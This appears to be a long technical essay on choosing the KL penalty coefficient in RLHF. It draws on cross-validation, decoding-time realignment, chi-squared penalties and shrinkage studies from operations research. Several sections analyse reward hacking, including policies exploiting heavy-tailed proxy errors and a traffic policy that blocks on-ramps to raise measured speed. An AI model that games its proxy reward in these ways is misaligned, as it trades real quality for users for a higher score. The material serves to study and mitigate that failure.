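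The number of samples needed may be much higher. In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026), the exact condition is that the sample size must be large compared with the probability ratio π_β/π_ref for nearly every response from the target policy. The KL divergence is only the average log ratio. If proxy rewards are normally distributed, the log ratio has a standard deviation of √(2 · KL), or about 4.5 at 10 nats. About one in six of the target policy's responses then has a ratio above exp(14.5), so a reliable estimate would need millions of samples. With only 22,000, more than half of the target policy's responses would have a higher proxy reward than the best one in the sample.

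Too small a sample can also look adequate. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the usual estimate of the variance can be small long before the method has converged. They suggest sampling until the largest weight's share of the total weight is small on average, for example below 0.01. They give a counterexample in which this check fails because a rare but important outcome has not yet appeared in the sample.

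Starting from a policy closer to the target reduces the number of samples needed. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) mentions tempering, which moves to the target through intermediate distributions. In the normal case, the KL divergence between the target and a policy trained at twice the target β is a quarter of that between the target and the reference. For a target 10 nats from the reference, the remaining divergence is 2.5 nats, and the rule gives about 12 samples instead of 22,000. This makes it feasible to test nearby coefficients after one training run, provided the trained policy is close to its tilted optimum or the weights correct for the difference.

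### Three costs of cross-validation

The first drawback of holding out preferences is that they can't also train the reward model. Stone notes that a leave-one-out score strictly applies to samples of n − 1 observations. With five folds the difference in sample size is larger, because each reward model is trained on only 80% of the data. Suppose the noise variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data, and that with all the data, noise and signal would each have a variance of 2. With β₀ = 0.1, cross-validation would then estimate an optimal coefficient of 0.225 instead of 0.2. With a reward model refitted to all the data, 0.225 would still achieve 99% of the best possible improvement. Keeping the reward model fitted to 80% of the data would lower the best possible improvement by 11%, so refitting is worthwhile. After refitting, the developers should check that the scale of the rewards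 hasn't changed, since β depends on it.

A second problem is that the chosen coefficient's score tends to be too optimistic, as with unbiased risk estimates, so developers need fresh judgments to measure the final policy. Stone gives an example that uses measurements from 27 satellites to estimate the shape of the Earth's gravitational field. Leave-one-out compared models with different numbers of terms and chose eight, with an error score of 1.17. Stone then repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of model, with each satellite left out in turn. The error score rose about 40%, to 1.63, even though the chosen model changed for only two of the 27 satellites. So cross-validation can select a sensible coefficient but give it a misleading score. Scoring every candidate on the same prompts helps in comparing them, because some of the luck then affects them all equally.

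Third, cross-validation requires a lot of computing. Each value of β needs its own training run, and each fold needs its own reward model. Comparing six coefficients with five folds would take 30 runs, which is trivial for ridge regression but prohibitive for large language models.

### Decoding-time realignment

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show how to imitate other coefficients after training at just one. Their method, DeRa, relies on the fact that a tilted policy contains the reward it was trained on:

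r(x, y)/β = log π_β(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) + log Z(x).

Multiplying this by a number α and tilting the reference by the result gives the policy for coefficient β/α:

π_{β/α}(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1−α) · π_β(y | x)^α.

Setting α (λ in Liu and colleagues' notation) to 0 gives the reference policy, 1 gives the trained policy, and 0.5 gives the policy for twice the training coefficient. Values above 1 extrapolate to coefficients smaller than the one used in training. Changing α doesn't require running the reward model again.

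The formula is exact for whole responses, but its normalising constant is a sum over every possible response. DeRa therefore mixes the models one token at a time. Each model produces a list of logits, which are unnormalised log-probabilities for the next token, and DeRa samples from

softmax[α · (trained logits) + (1 − α) · (reference logits)].

DeRa omits a factor that the exact mixture includes in each token's probability, the sum of π_ref^(1−α) · π_β^α over all continuations after that token. The factor is 1 if the models agree about the continuations. If they disagree, it is below 1 for α between 0 and 1, so DeRa picks such tokens too often. For α above 1, disagreement makes the factor greater than 1, with no upper limit, which suggests that extrapolation is riskier than interpolation.

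In a toy task, a small model earned reward only for summaries within a certain range of lengths. Policies from DeRa and policies retrained at the matching KL coefficients earned similar rewards and produced summaries with similar length distributions.

In a more realistic test on summarizing Reddit posts, Liu and colleagues trained a policy at β = 0.1 and used DeRa to imitate coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.01. Google's PaLM 2 judged the summaries of 1,000 held-out posts. DeRa's win rates were generally close to those of retrained policies, and both indicated that a coefficient below 0.1 would be better. On another measure, whether a policy assigns higher probability to the summaries people preferred, the gap between DeRa and retraining widened as α increased.

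This was close to a hold-out test of β, because the judge, PaLM 2, was not the reward model used in training. The result still depends on PaLM 2 not sharing that reward model's errors.

Liu and colleagues also applied DeRa to Zephyr-7b, an open chat model trained at β = 0.1. Scores on MT-Bench, a set of 160 questions graded by GPT-4, were already near their peak at 0.1 and fell only slightly at 0.2. A model retrained at 0.2 scored 7.23 out of 10, compared with 7.37 for the original. But the stronger penalty preserved more of the model's ability in mathematics and gave a higher average on a separate set of benchmarks. The better coefficient therefore depends on what the held-out evaluation measures.

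DeRa runs two models at once, which doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Liu and colleagues suggest using it to find promising coefficients and then retraining only with those.

### An extension to image models

Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, adapt the method to diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise in many small steps. Each step samples from a normal distribution, and a mixture of the kind DeRa uses is then also normal. If both models have the same variance at a step, the mixture keeps that variance and has the mean

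(1 − α) · (reference mean) + α · (trained mean).

Manujith and colleagues assume that each step is approximately normal and that α lies between 0 and 1. Mixing step by step again approximates mixing the distributions of finished images.

They trained the image model SDXL at six coefficients and compared DeRaDiff's images with those of the retrained models on 500 prompts. For α up to 1, the average errors on three automatic scores ranged from 0.15% to 0.43% of the mean score. But the scores barely change with β, so these percentages make the method look more accurate than it is for choosing a coefficient. The table shows one of the scores, PickScore, which predicts human preferences. All DeRaDiff values come from the model trained at β = 2,000.

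| Target β | α | Retrained model | DeRaDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 0.2273 | 0.2243 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.2314 | 0.2296 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.2313 | 0.2313 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.2311 | 0.2312 |
| 8,000 | 0.25 | 0.2312 | 0.2309 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.2308 | 0.2305 |

DeRaDiff correctly shows that a coefficient of 500 is much too small. It would select 2,000 instead of 1,000, with almost no loss in performance here. But its errors are about as large as the differences between the good coefficients, so it rules out bad values more reliably than it ranks good ones.

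Each training run took about 336 GPU-hours. Replacing N runs with one saves a fraction 1 − 1/N of the training compute, or 80% for five coefficients, not counting the extra compute needed to generate images with two models. Because interpolation is more accurate, it makes sense to train at the low end of the plausible range and use DeRaDiff to imitate larger coefficients. Manujith and colleagues found that this can work even when the trained model has exploited its reward. Starting from a model trained with a coefficient of 500, they recovered much of the style and detail of images from one trained at 2,000.

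### Comparison with a regularisation path

A regularisation path is the set of solutions at every penalty strength. In ridge regression, one matrix decomposition gives the whole path exactly, and generalised cross-validation scores each point on it from the same data. DeRa provides something similar for policies. Apart from a normalising constant, the log-probability of a response is linear in 1/β, so the reference and one trained policy determine the policy at every other β.

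The policy path is less exact because of the token-by-token approximation and because training may not reach the tilted optimum. If training stops early, the mixtures still run from the reference to the trained policy, but their labels β/α are wrong. Developers can still choose the best mixture and use it directly, but retraining at its labelled coefficient may not reproduce it.

Evaluation also takes more work, because each point on the policy path needs new responses and new judgments, or enough samples for reweighting. Leaving out preferences has no shortcut either, because a reward model fitted to different data leads to a different trained policy. Five folds and six coefficients would require 30 training runs. DeRa would reduce that to five, or to one with a single hold-out split.

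## Mathematical evidence: reward errors that a coefficient cannot correct

Cross-validation, empirical Bayes and risk estimates are all ways to find the best KL coefficient β. With some kinds of reward error, even the best β gives a poor policy. Whether β can help depends on how extreme the errors are and how they relate to the true reward, as well as on their variance.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A reward distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability p(t) of a reward above t falls more slowly than exponentially as t grows. This means that for every a > 0, p(t) is eventually larger than exp(−at). Financial returns are a familiar example.

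In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso consider the case where the proxy rewards of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. They prove that for any target, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy within that divergence of the reference has an average proxy reward above the target.

Their proof constructs the policy. Pick a high threshold t, raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, and scale down the rest. These responses all score more than t, so they add at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about

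(c/t) · log(1/p(t)).

With heavy tails, log(1/p(t)) < a·t for any a > 0 once t is large enough, so the divergence is below a·c. The divergence therefore goes to zero as t grows, while the gain stays at c or more.

For example, let p(t) = 1/t³ for t above 1, so the reference policy's average reward is 1.5. A policy that raises the probability of scoring above 1,000 to 1% has an average reward of about 16.5 and a KL divergence of 0.15 from the reference. Raising the probability of scoring above 100,000 to 0.01% gives the same average with a divergence of only 0.0024. If the rewards were normal with the same variance, the same gain would require a divergence of 150.

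If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the reference can't raise its average much, so nearly all the extra proxy reward is error. No β prevents this, because the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's responses is infinite at every β. The tilted policy therefore doesn't exist, and the penalised objective has no maximum.

Kwa and colleagues note that the low-divergence policies are one family among many, and that training might instead reach a high reward and a high divergence together, perhaps with a good true reward. They consider failure more likely when developers cap the divergence or adjust β to hold it at a target. Training can then raise the proxy reward most efficiently by making rare exploits more extreme, lowering ordinary quality.

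A model with a limited response length has a highest possible reward, so the theorem applies only approximately. Developers can also clip the rewards to a fixed range, which removes the heavy tail but introduces a new error if the true reward is heavy-tailed, as it would be for a model that trades stocks.

### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues prove that lowering β toward zero raises the true reward without limit if the errors and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit.

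The independence assumption is hard to weaken, even to the condition that errors average zero at every level of true reward. In an example adapted from one of theirs, true rewards are standard normal. The proxy is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from the mean, and has normal errors with mean zero and variance 4 for the rest. As β falls, the tilted policy increasingly gives mediocre responses that the proxy overrates, and its average true reward approaches 1. With an exact proxy, the average would grow without limit.

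Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. They model optimisation as keeping only responses with a proxy reward above a threshold, then raising the threshold. If the true reward and the error are jointly normal and the true reward has the larger variance, the true reward keeps rising with the threshold, whatever the correlation between them.

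Under the same normal model, a tilted policy's expected true reward exceeds the reference policy's by Cov(R, r)/β, where the covariance is taken over the reference's responses. Lowering β therefore either always helps or always hurts, depending on the sign of the covariance. Jointly normal errors can't produce the rise and fall in true reward seen in overoptimisation, so a developer who fits a normal model to the scores has ruled out by assumption the problem that β is meant to solve.

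Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors occur mainly on bad responses. The true reward is never negative and averages 1, but for one choice of parameters it averages about 0.0001 among responses that score above 100. The true reward falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, because in this example a large error is then stronger evidence of a bad response.

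### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the reward distributions of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. They also had a Llama 7B chat model write 16,000 short texts, which they scored with Starling.

Starling's scores for the Llama texts were close to normally distributed, as were the small model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. The best one they found was so improbable under the Llama model that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence. Doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

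This is moderately good evidence against heavy tails in these two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, although they suggest it. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent of the true reward either. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

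### Which errors a KL penalty protects against

The adversarial interpretation by Brekelmans and colleagues makes the boundary more precise. Their imaginary opponent may lower rewards by any amounts Δ that keep the reference's average of exp(Δ/β) at or below one. For all such changes, they prove that

average changed reward ≥ E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

So if the proxy overrates responses by amounts within this limit, the penalised objective is a lower bound on the true reward. Doubling β doubles the size of the errors the guarantee covers.

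For heavy-tailed overrating, the average of exp(Δ/β) is infinite at every β, so these errors are outside the limit however cautious the developers are. If the errors on the reference's responses are normal with mean zero and variance σ², they satisfy the limit after subtracting a constant, and the guarantee becomes

E[R] ≥ E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − σ²/(2β).

The bound holds however the errors depend on the true reward. It is tightest at β = σ/√(2 · KL), where the policy's responses are overrated by at most σ√(2 · KL) on average. At a divergence of 6.9, that is 3.7 standard deviations of the error. This guarantee is weak, and a developer who relied on it would often keep the reference policy.

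Brekelmans and colleagues also analyse other divergences, including χ². With a χ² penalty, the limit on the opponent involves the squares of the changes instead of their exponentials. Many heavy-tailed errors have a finite average square.

### Correlated proxies and the χ² penalty

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a quantity developers could measure, the correlation ρ between the proxy reward and the true reward on the reference policy's responses. They call a proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy.

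Let s and s_R be the standard deviations of the proxy and true rewards on the reference's responses. Let D be the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the same responses, which is twice the χ² divergence as defined earlier. Their theorem says that the policy's improvement in true reward over the reference is at least

(s_R/(ρs)) · [improvement in proxy reward − s√(1 − ρ²) · √D].

To prove the bound, we rescale both rewards to have mean zero and variance one on the reference's responses, then subtract ρ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − ρ² under the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average under another policy is at most √((1 − ρ²) · D), and rearranging gives the bound.

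The theorem also supplies a coefficient. To maximise the bound, developers should subtract √D from the proxy reward with weight

s√(1 − ρ²).

With independent noise, as in earlier sections, ρ² equals the reliability B and s² equals τ² + σ², so the coefficient reduces to σ. Empirical Bayes and risk estimates need the same quantity, but the theorem requires neither independence nor normal errors. A sample of trusted ratings would be enough to estimate ρ, and random noise in those ratings would lower the estimate, which errs toward caution.

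The χ² penalty works where KL fails because it grows with the probability ratio rather than with its logarithm. In the heavy-tailed example with a threshold of 1,000, D is about 100,000. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the penalty would be about 120, far more than the gain of 15.

The three responses used earlier, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0, also show the difference. The correlation is 0.49, which gives a coefficient of 0.59. The best policy under this penalty never gives the first response, and gives the second 57% of the time and the third 43%. Its true reward is 0.57, compared with 0.30 for the reference and 0.38 for the KL-tilted policy at its best β. The penalty limits the damage but does not show which rewards are wrong, so the policy still gives the third response far too often.

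The bound can also be too conservative. For any correlation strictly between zero and one, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound is never above zero. Maximising the bound then guarantees only that the resulting policy is no worse than the reference.

### The exact worst case

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the bound by solving for the worst true reward function that has the given correlation with the proxy. If z is the rescaled proxy reward and E[z] its average under the policy, the policy should maximise

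E[z] − (√(1 − ρ²)/ρ) · √(D − E[z]²).

The coefficient is larger than before, but the penalty applies only to part of D. The subtracted term, E[z]², is the part of the policy's movement that follows the proxy reward linearly. This part carries no risk because, if the policy multiplies each response's probability by 1 + k(r − average r), the true reward changes by exactly k · Cov(R, r), and the correlation determines this covariance.

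For the three responses, the best policy has this linear form with k = 2. It gives the second response 60% of the time and the third 40%, for a true reward of 0.60. Its improvement would be 0.30 under every true reward function with the same spread and correlation. The earlier bound guaranteed an improvement of only 0.16 for the policy that maximizes it.

### Experiments with the χ² penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties on five tasks. In the traffic task, the proxy is average speed and the true reward depends on total commuting time. A policy trained without a penalty blocks the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway can go faster. In the language-model task, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward.

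In tasks with many steps, a small change in each action can lead to very different situations. The researchers therefore also penalised differences in how often the policy visits each combination of situation and action. For a language model that gives a single response, this is the same as penalising differences in the response probabilities. The table gives median true rewards over five runs.

| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visits |
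|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 |
| Insulin dosing | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 |
| Language model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 |

The χ² penalty on visits did better than the usual KL penalty on every task, but for the language model the difference is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. Much of the advantage on the other tasks comes from penalising visits instead of actions. For example, a KL penalty on visits reached −48,900 for insulin dosing.

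Every penalised result uses whichever of the coefficients tried gave the highest true reward. The experiments therefore compare penalties at their oracle coefficients and do not test whether s√(1 − ρ²) is a good choice. The χ² penalty tended to work well over a wider range of coefficients, which is encouraging for developers who must choose one without seeing the true reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng report that their method beat the χ² penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues in worst-case reward on all their tasks. This is partly to be expected, since their method maximises worst-case reward. It also had a higher and steadier average reward over a large range of correlations between the proxy and the true reward, which is the stronger result.

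### χ² preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues arrived at a χ² penalty while addressing a different problem, the lack of data on rare responses. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO treats β · log(π/π_ref) as a response's reward and maximises the probability of the annotators' choices under the Bradley–Terry model.

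Their method, χPO, replaces log(π/π_ref) with

π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref),

which corresponds to penalising the sum of the χ² and KL divergences. If the rewards span a range of R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about exp(R/β). Under the combined penalty the factor is at most of the order of 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

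Huang and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants, the policy's loss relative to any target policy is at most

√(C/n) + βC + 1/(βn),

where n is the number of preference pairs and C is one plus the target's D. The best β depends on C, which developers don't know. But if they simply make β proportional to 1/√n, the loss is at most about C/√n, compared with √(C/n) for the ideal choice. For a target with C = 4, not knowing C doubles the bound. No comparable choice exists for KL in their examples. Still, the constants grow exponentially with the range of the rewards, so the theorem tells developers how fast β should fall as data accumulate and not what value to use.

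### When the preferred response always wins

In DPO, β can lose its effect altogether. This follows from a short calculation with the DPO objective, assuming the policy can set each response's probability freely. Suppose annotators prefer one response to another with probability p. DPO then multiplies the reference's odds between the two by

(p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

If p = 0.9, the factor is 9 at β = 1 and about 1.25 at β = 10, so β restrains the policy as intended. If p = 1, the factor is infinite at every β. The objective keeps improving as the probability of the rejected response goes to zero, and a larger β doesn't move the optimum.

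This can happen even when annotators disagree. If each pair appears only once in the data, the preferred response has won every recorded comparison, even if half of all annotators would have chosen the other one. Then only early stopping, or the model's inability to fit every pair separately, restrains the policy. A separate reward model with finite scores would make β effective again. χPO clips the reward differences, so pushing them beyond a fixed limit gains nothing.

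Shrinkage could help here, but it would have to apply to the preferences. One simple rule adds an imaginary win and loss to each pair's record, which turns one win out of one into two out of three. DPO's target odds then rise by a factor of 2^(1/β), so β has an effect again.

### A limit exists, but where?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how many bits of information about the true reward a designer would have to give an AI system to make unlimited optimisation safe. In their model, the answer is at least a base number of bits divided by the highest probability with which a capable system could bring about any one outcome. Suppose an average true reward of 0.5 counts as safe, optimising an unrelated reward would give an average true reward of about 0.01, and the system can bring about no outcome with probability above one in a million.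 The bound is then about 2.3 million bits. This bound assumes that the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of another. A second version of the model lets similar outcomes share a reward, but the researchers expect the requirement to remain very large.

Marklund and colleagues prove that even a little information is useful when optimisation is limited, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. They start from the best behaviour available without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward, and add a KL penalty toward it. For any number of bits of information, however small, some proxy and some penalty strength give a higher average true reward than this starting behaviour. The only condition is that the policies tied for best without this knowledge sometimes differ in the true reward they achieve.

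The theorem doesn't specify the penalty strength or establish that a particular reward model is one of the useful proxies. The covariance identity from the section on cross-validation partly addresses the second limitation. If the proxy is bounded and positively correlated with the true reward on the reference's responses, every sufficiently large β improves on the reference.

How large β must be for the tilted policy to beat the reference depends on the true rewards, which can't be inferred from the proxy. For the three responses with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0, the tilted policy beats the reference at any β above 0.56 and does worse below that. If the third response had a true reward of 0.5 instead of 0, the tilted policy would beat the reference at every β. The proxy rewards and reference probabilities are the same in both cases, so finding the threshold requires judgments from outside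 the proxy.

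## Experiments on decision problems with a known answer

Developers never see the true reward, so they can't check directly whether a tuning method has chosen a good coefficient. Operations researchers and economists have studied simpler decisions with a similar structure, such as how much stock to order or which options to select. For these problems, they can compute or closely estimate each decision's true performance and find out which ways of tuning shrinkage work.

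### What goes wrong without shrinkage

Gupta, in *Optimization in the Small-Data, Large-Scale Regime*, gives an extreme example of choosing by raw scores. A decision maker must pick 1% of the options on a long list. Half the options are worth 1, and their scores have noise with a standard deviation of 1. The other half are worth 0, and their scores have noise with a standard deviation of 10. Nearly all the highest scores belong to worthless options, so picking them earns less than 10⁻⁸³ of the achievable value, while picking at random would earn half of it. The original example minimises a cost, so the signs are reversed here.

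Shrinking each score by its own reliability solves this problem. The true values have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so the reliability is 0.2 for the valuable options and 0.0025 for the worthless ones. After shrinkage toward 0.5, the top 1% is almost all valuable options, and the decision maker earns nearly the full value.

Scarce data limit even good methods. Gupta cites a theorem showing that when options have true values of 1 or −1 and their scores have a noise variance of 1, no method can guarantee more than about 84% of the value that a fully informed decision maker would earn.

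### Pooling 10,000 stocking problems

A shop must decide how much of a product to stock before it knows the demand. If running short by one unit costs nine times as much as having one unit left over, the best stock level is the 90th percentile of demand. If the shop has 20 past observations of demand, the obvious rule is to stock their 90th percentile.

Gupta and Kallus (2019), in *Data-Pooling in Stochastic Optimization*, simulated 10,000 such problems with 20 observations each. They compared the obvious rule with one that shrinks each product's sales record toward an anchor, a distribution that serves as the prior guess. It adds m imaginary observations from the anchor to the N real ones, so the real data keep a weight of N/(N + m). All the products share one value of m, and leave-one-out cross-validation chooses it:

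- For each candidate m, remove one observation and work out the stock level from the rest of that product's data and the anchor.
- Charge the cost that this stock level would have incurred on the removed observation.
- Repeat for every observation of every product, and keep the m with the lowest total cost.

This rule, called Shrunken-SAA, cut the extra loss from not knowing the true demand by over 80%. (SAA stands for sample average approximation, the usual name for optimising against the raw data.) As with the James–Stein rule, one can estimate how much shrinkage each product needs by using the data from all the products together, even though their data were independent.

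Gupta and Kallus prove that, for many kinds of problem, the shortfall from the best m decreases roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of problems, even if each problem has little data. Developers similarly have only a few scores per prompt but many prompts, which usually share one β.

### Better estimates and worse decisions

The choice between tuning methods often matters little for squared error. Alberto Abadie and Maximilian Kasy showed in a 2019 article that when there are many parameters to estimate, tuning by SURE or cross-validation leads to a squared error close to that of the best possible setting. The effect of tuning on decisions is less predictable, because a better estimate may lead to the same decision or to a worse one.

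In one example from Gupta and Kallus, each problem has a yes-or-no outcome, and the decision maker has to say which is more likely. Suppose "yes" is always more likely but the anchor gives it a probability below one half. Shrinkage then makes the decision maker require more evidence before saying "yes", so it can never improve a decision and sometimes makes a correct one wrong.

With a true probability of 0.7, an anchor of 0.3 and 11 observations, the rule without shrinkage decides correctly 92% of the time. Adding 1.3 imaginary observations reduces the squared error of the estimated probability by 11% but changes no decisions. Adding five lowers the share of correct decisions to 79%.

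The reverse happens in another of their examples, where the products have very different demand distributions, so the James–Stein formula gives almost no shrinkage. But every product has the same best stock level, and shrinking all the way to the anchor gives that level. The right amount of shrinkage therefore depends on the cost of each decision as well as on the ratio of noise to signal.

Leave-one-out chose values of m at or near the best ones in simulations with about ten observations per problem and true probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9. With an anchor of 0.3, the best and chosen values were both zero. With an anchor of 0.75, both were about 16. When the anchor was 0.3 but the penalty for missing a "yes" was a quarter of the penalty for wrongly predicting one, the best m was 2.2 and leave-one-out chose 2.4.

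Gupta and Kallus explain these results by splitting the leave-one-out cost into two parts. One is the apparent cost of the decisions on the data used to make them. The other is instability, which measures how much the cost of an observation rises when the decision maker decides without it. Shrinkage raises the apparent cost and usually reduces instability. With the anchor of 0.3, however, a little shrinkage moved the estimates closer to one half, where a single observation can reverse the decision. This raised instability as well, so shrinkage did not help.

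### Drug-store sales

The same study used sales records from 1,115 stores of a European pharmacy chain. Average daily sales ranged from 3,183 to 23,400, and the distributions differed a lot between stores. Gupta and Kallus treated each store's sales as demand for a single product, with a target at the 95th percentile. They drew ten days of data per store from the historical distributions and calculated the true cost of each decision.

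With many stores, choosing the shrinkage by leave-one-out improved on no shrinkage by about 10–15%, compared with 5–10% for a James–Stein formula designed for squared error. Leave-one-out gave the anchor at least three times as much weight as a store's own ten observations, whereas the James–Stein formula applied almost no shrinkage. Even with only ten stores, the decision-based leave-one-out rule was clearly better than no shrinkage.

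The choice of anchor also mattered. Shrinking toward the average distribution of all the stores worked better than shrinking toward a uniform distribution, and about as well as optimising the anchor. For a language model, the anchor is the reference policy, and developers who tune only β leave it fixed.

A more realistic test used ten randomly chosen days to make the decisions and ten other days to judge them. The ranking of the methods was the same. Using two or five folds also worked well, which would reduce the computation. With much more data per store, all the methods came close to the best possible decisions.

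### When leaving data out costs too much

Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong (2021), in *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization*, show how leave-one-out can mislead when there are only three observations. A decision maker faces 100 projects and can accept any number of them. Fourteen are worth 1 each and the other 86 are worth −1 each. Each observation has a noise variance of 2, and the decision maker accepts every project whose average observation is positive. The table shows averages over a million simulations, for decisions based on three observations and on two.

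| | Three observations | Two observations |
|---|---|---|
| True performance | 2.97 | −1.87 |
| Apparent performance | 18.36 | 22.33 |
| Leave-one-out estimate | −1.86 | −9.98 |
| Variance Gradient Correction | 2.95 | −1.89 |

The apparent performance is far too high because of the optimizer's curse. The leave-one-out estimate of −1.86 is almost exactly right for decisions based on two observations, but the decision maker has three. Leaving out one of the three observations raises the noise variance of each average by half, which is enough here to turn a gain into a loss. Anyone who trusted the estimate would accept no projects and miss a real gain of 2.97. The corresponding mistake in reward training would be to keep the reference policy when training would have improved it.

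The error shrinks with more data, though slowly at first. With four observations, the true performance would be 6.14 and the leave-one-out estimate would average 2.97. In the stocking problems, leaving out one of 20 observations raised the noise variance by only about 5%, which helps explain why the method worked there.

A poor estimate of performance can still lead to a reasonable choice of setting. Suppose the decision maker may also choose how high an average has to be before accepting a project. With three observations the best threshold is 0.61, which raises the performance from 2.97 to 7.48. Leave-one-out would choose the best threshold for two observations, which is 0.91. Applied to all three, this threshold gives 6.79, or 91% of the best result. (These figures assume enough projects to determine each threshold precisely.)

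The best threshold in this example is proportional to the noise variance, so multiplying 0.91 by two thirds would correct it exactly. Developers who choose β on part of their preference data could try a similar correction, but they would need to know how the noise depends on the amount of data.

Gupta and Rusmevichientong had earlier proved that for other decision problems, even very simple ones, hold-out, five-fold, ten-fold and leave-one-out cross-validation can all choose poor policies when data are scarce. They instead used Stein's lemma to correct a policy's apparent performance, which lets every observation contribute to the decision. They proved that the error of this correction becomes negligible as the number of uncertain values grows, for a class of linear problems in which a few constraints connect many separate decisions.

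### The Variance Gradient Correction

The correction in the table's last row also starts from the apparent performance and subtracts an estimate of its bias. Let V(z) be the highest apparent value the decision maker can achieve with scores z. If one score rises slightly, V rises in proportion to the weight the decision gives that option. The bias from an option is its weight times the error in its score, which is also the rate at which V would change if that error were scaled up.

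Nobody can enlarge an unknown error. However, if the error is normal with variance σ², multiplying it by 1 + t has the same effect on the score's distribution as adding fresh noise with variance (2t + t²)σ². The Variance Gradient Correction adds this noise to one score at a time and subtracts

(1/t) · [average of V after adding the noise − V(z)]

for each option. In the project example, only options with an average near zero contribute much, because fresh noise rarely changes the decision about the others.

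Gupta and colleagues prove that the bias of the correction vanishes as the step size t shrinks, but their bound on its variance grows. The variance also depends on how much redrawing a randomly chosen score changes a typical decision. At a fixed β, redrawing one response's score affects only the policy for that response's prompt, so tilted policies should be stable in this sense.

We can connect this method to the earlier estimate of a tilted policy's true reward. For a single prompt, the maximum of the KL-penalised objective is β log Z, and its slope with respect to r(y) is π_β(y). As t goes to zero, the correction therefore becomes

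(σ²/β) · (1 − Σ π_β(y)²),

which is the correction derived before from Stein's lemma. The two methods differ at β = 0, where the earlier formula breaks down. Fresh noise still changes the winner some of the time, so the Variance Gradient Correction still gives an estimate. For the three responses with proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and a noise variance of 1, a step size of 0.3 gives a correction of 0.32 and an estimated true reward of 1.68 instead of 2.00.

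Training under a cap on the KL divergence is even closer to the problem that Gupta and colleagues study, in which the objective is linear and the set of allowed decisions is known in advance. Their main bias result covers this case if the errors are normal and independent with known variances. If the variances are estimated, the bias increases by an amount that depends on how accurate the estimates are.

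### Sending drones alongside ambulances

Gupta and colleagues tested the correction on a problem based on emergency calls in Ontario, Canada. Drones can carry defibrillators to people in cardiac arrest, sometimes faster than an ambulance. The planner chooses depots from 31 possible sites and decides which calls should get a drone, using noisy predictions of how much time each drone would save. Each candidate policy averages the noisy prediction with a simpler one based on drone travel time, and a setting controls the amount of shrinkage. The researchers fixed the true time savings in advance, so they could calculate how well every policy performed.

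When the planner had two predictions for each time, two-fold cross-validation remained biased as the number of calls rose to 3,200, because it evaluated policies based on half the data. The Variance Gradient Correction and the older Stein correction both became accurate as the problem grew, but the Stein correction changed more abruptly between nearby amounts of shrinkage, and its worst errors were generally larger.

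The two approaches chose more similar policies than one might expect from these estimates. In one comparison, the policy chosen with the Variance Gradient Correction saved 1.43% more time overall than the one chosen by cross-validation. It did slightly worse for patients within 600 seconds of a depot but saved 13.8% more time for patients further away, where the predictions mattered most.

With 100 observations, the correction estimated the performance of the three tested policies more accurately than cross-validation did with any number of folds from two to 100. Cross-validation with 20 folds came closest to matching the correction in choosing policies for distant patients, but the planner would not have known to use 20.

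This is good evidence that a correction can beat cross-validation when the correction's assumptions hold, but it is weaker evidence about reward models, because the simulated noise was exactly normal and the researchers supplied its variance.

### Estimating the value of a sharp cut-off

A rule that accepts every option above a threshold has no exactly unbiased estimate, because the decision's slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite. The earlier formula fails at β = 0 for the same reason.

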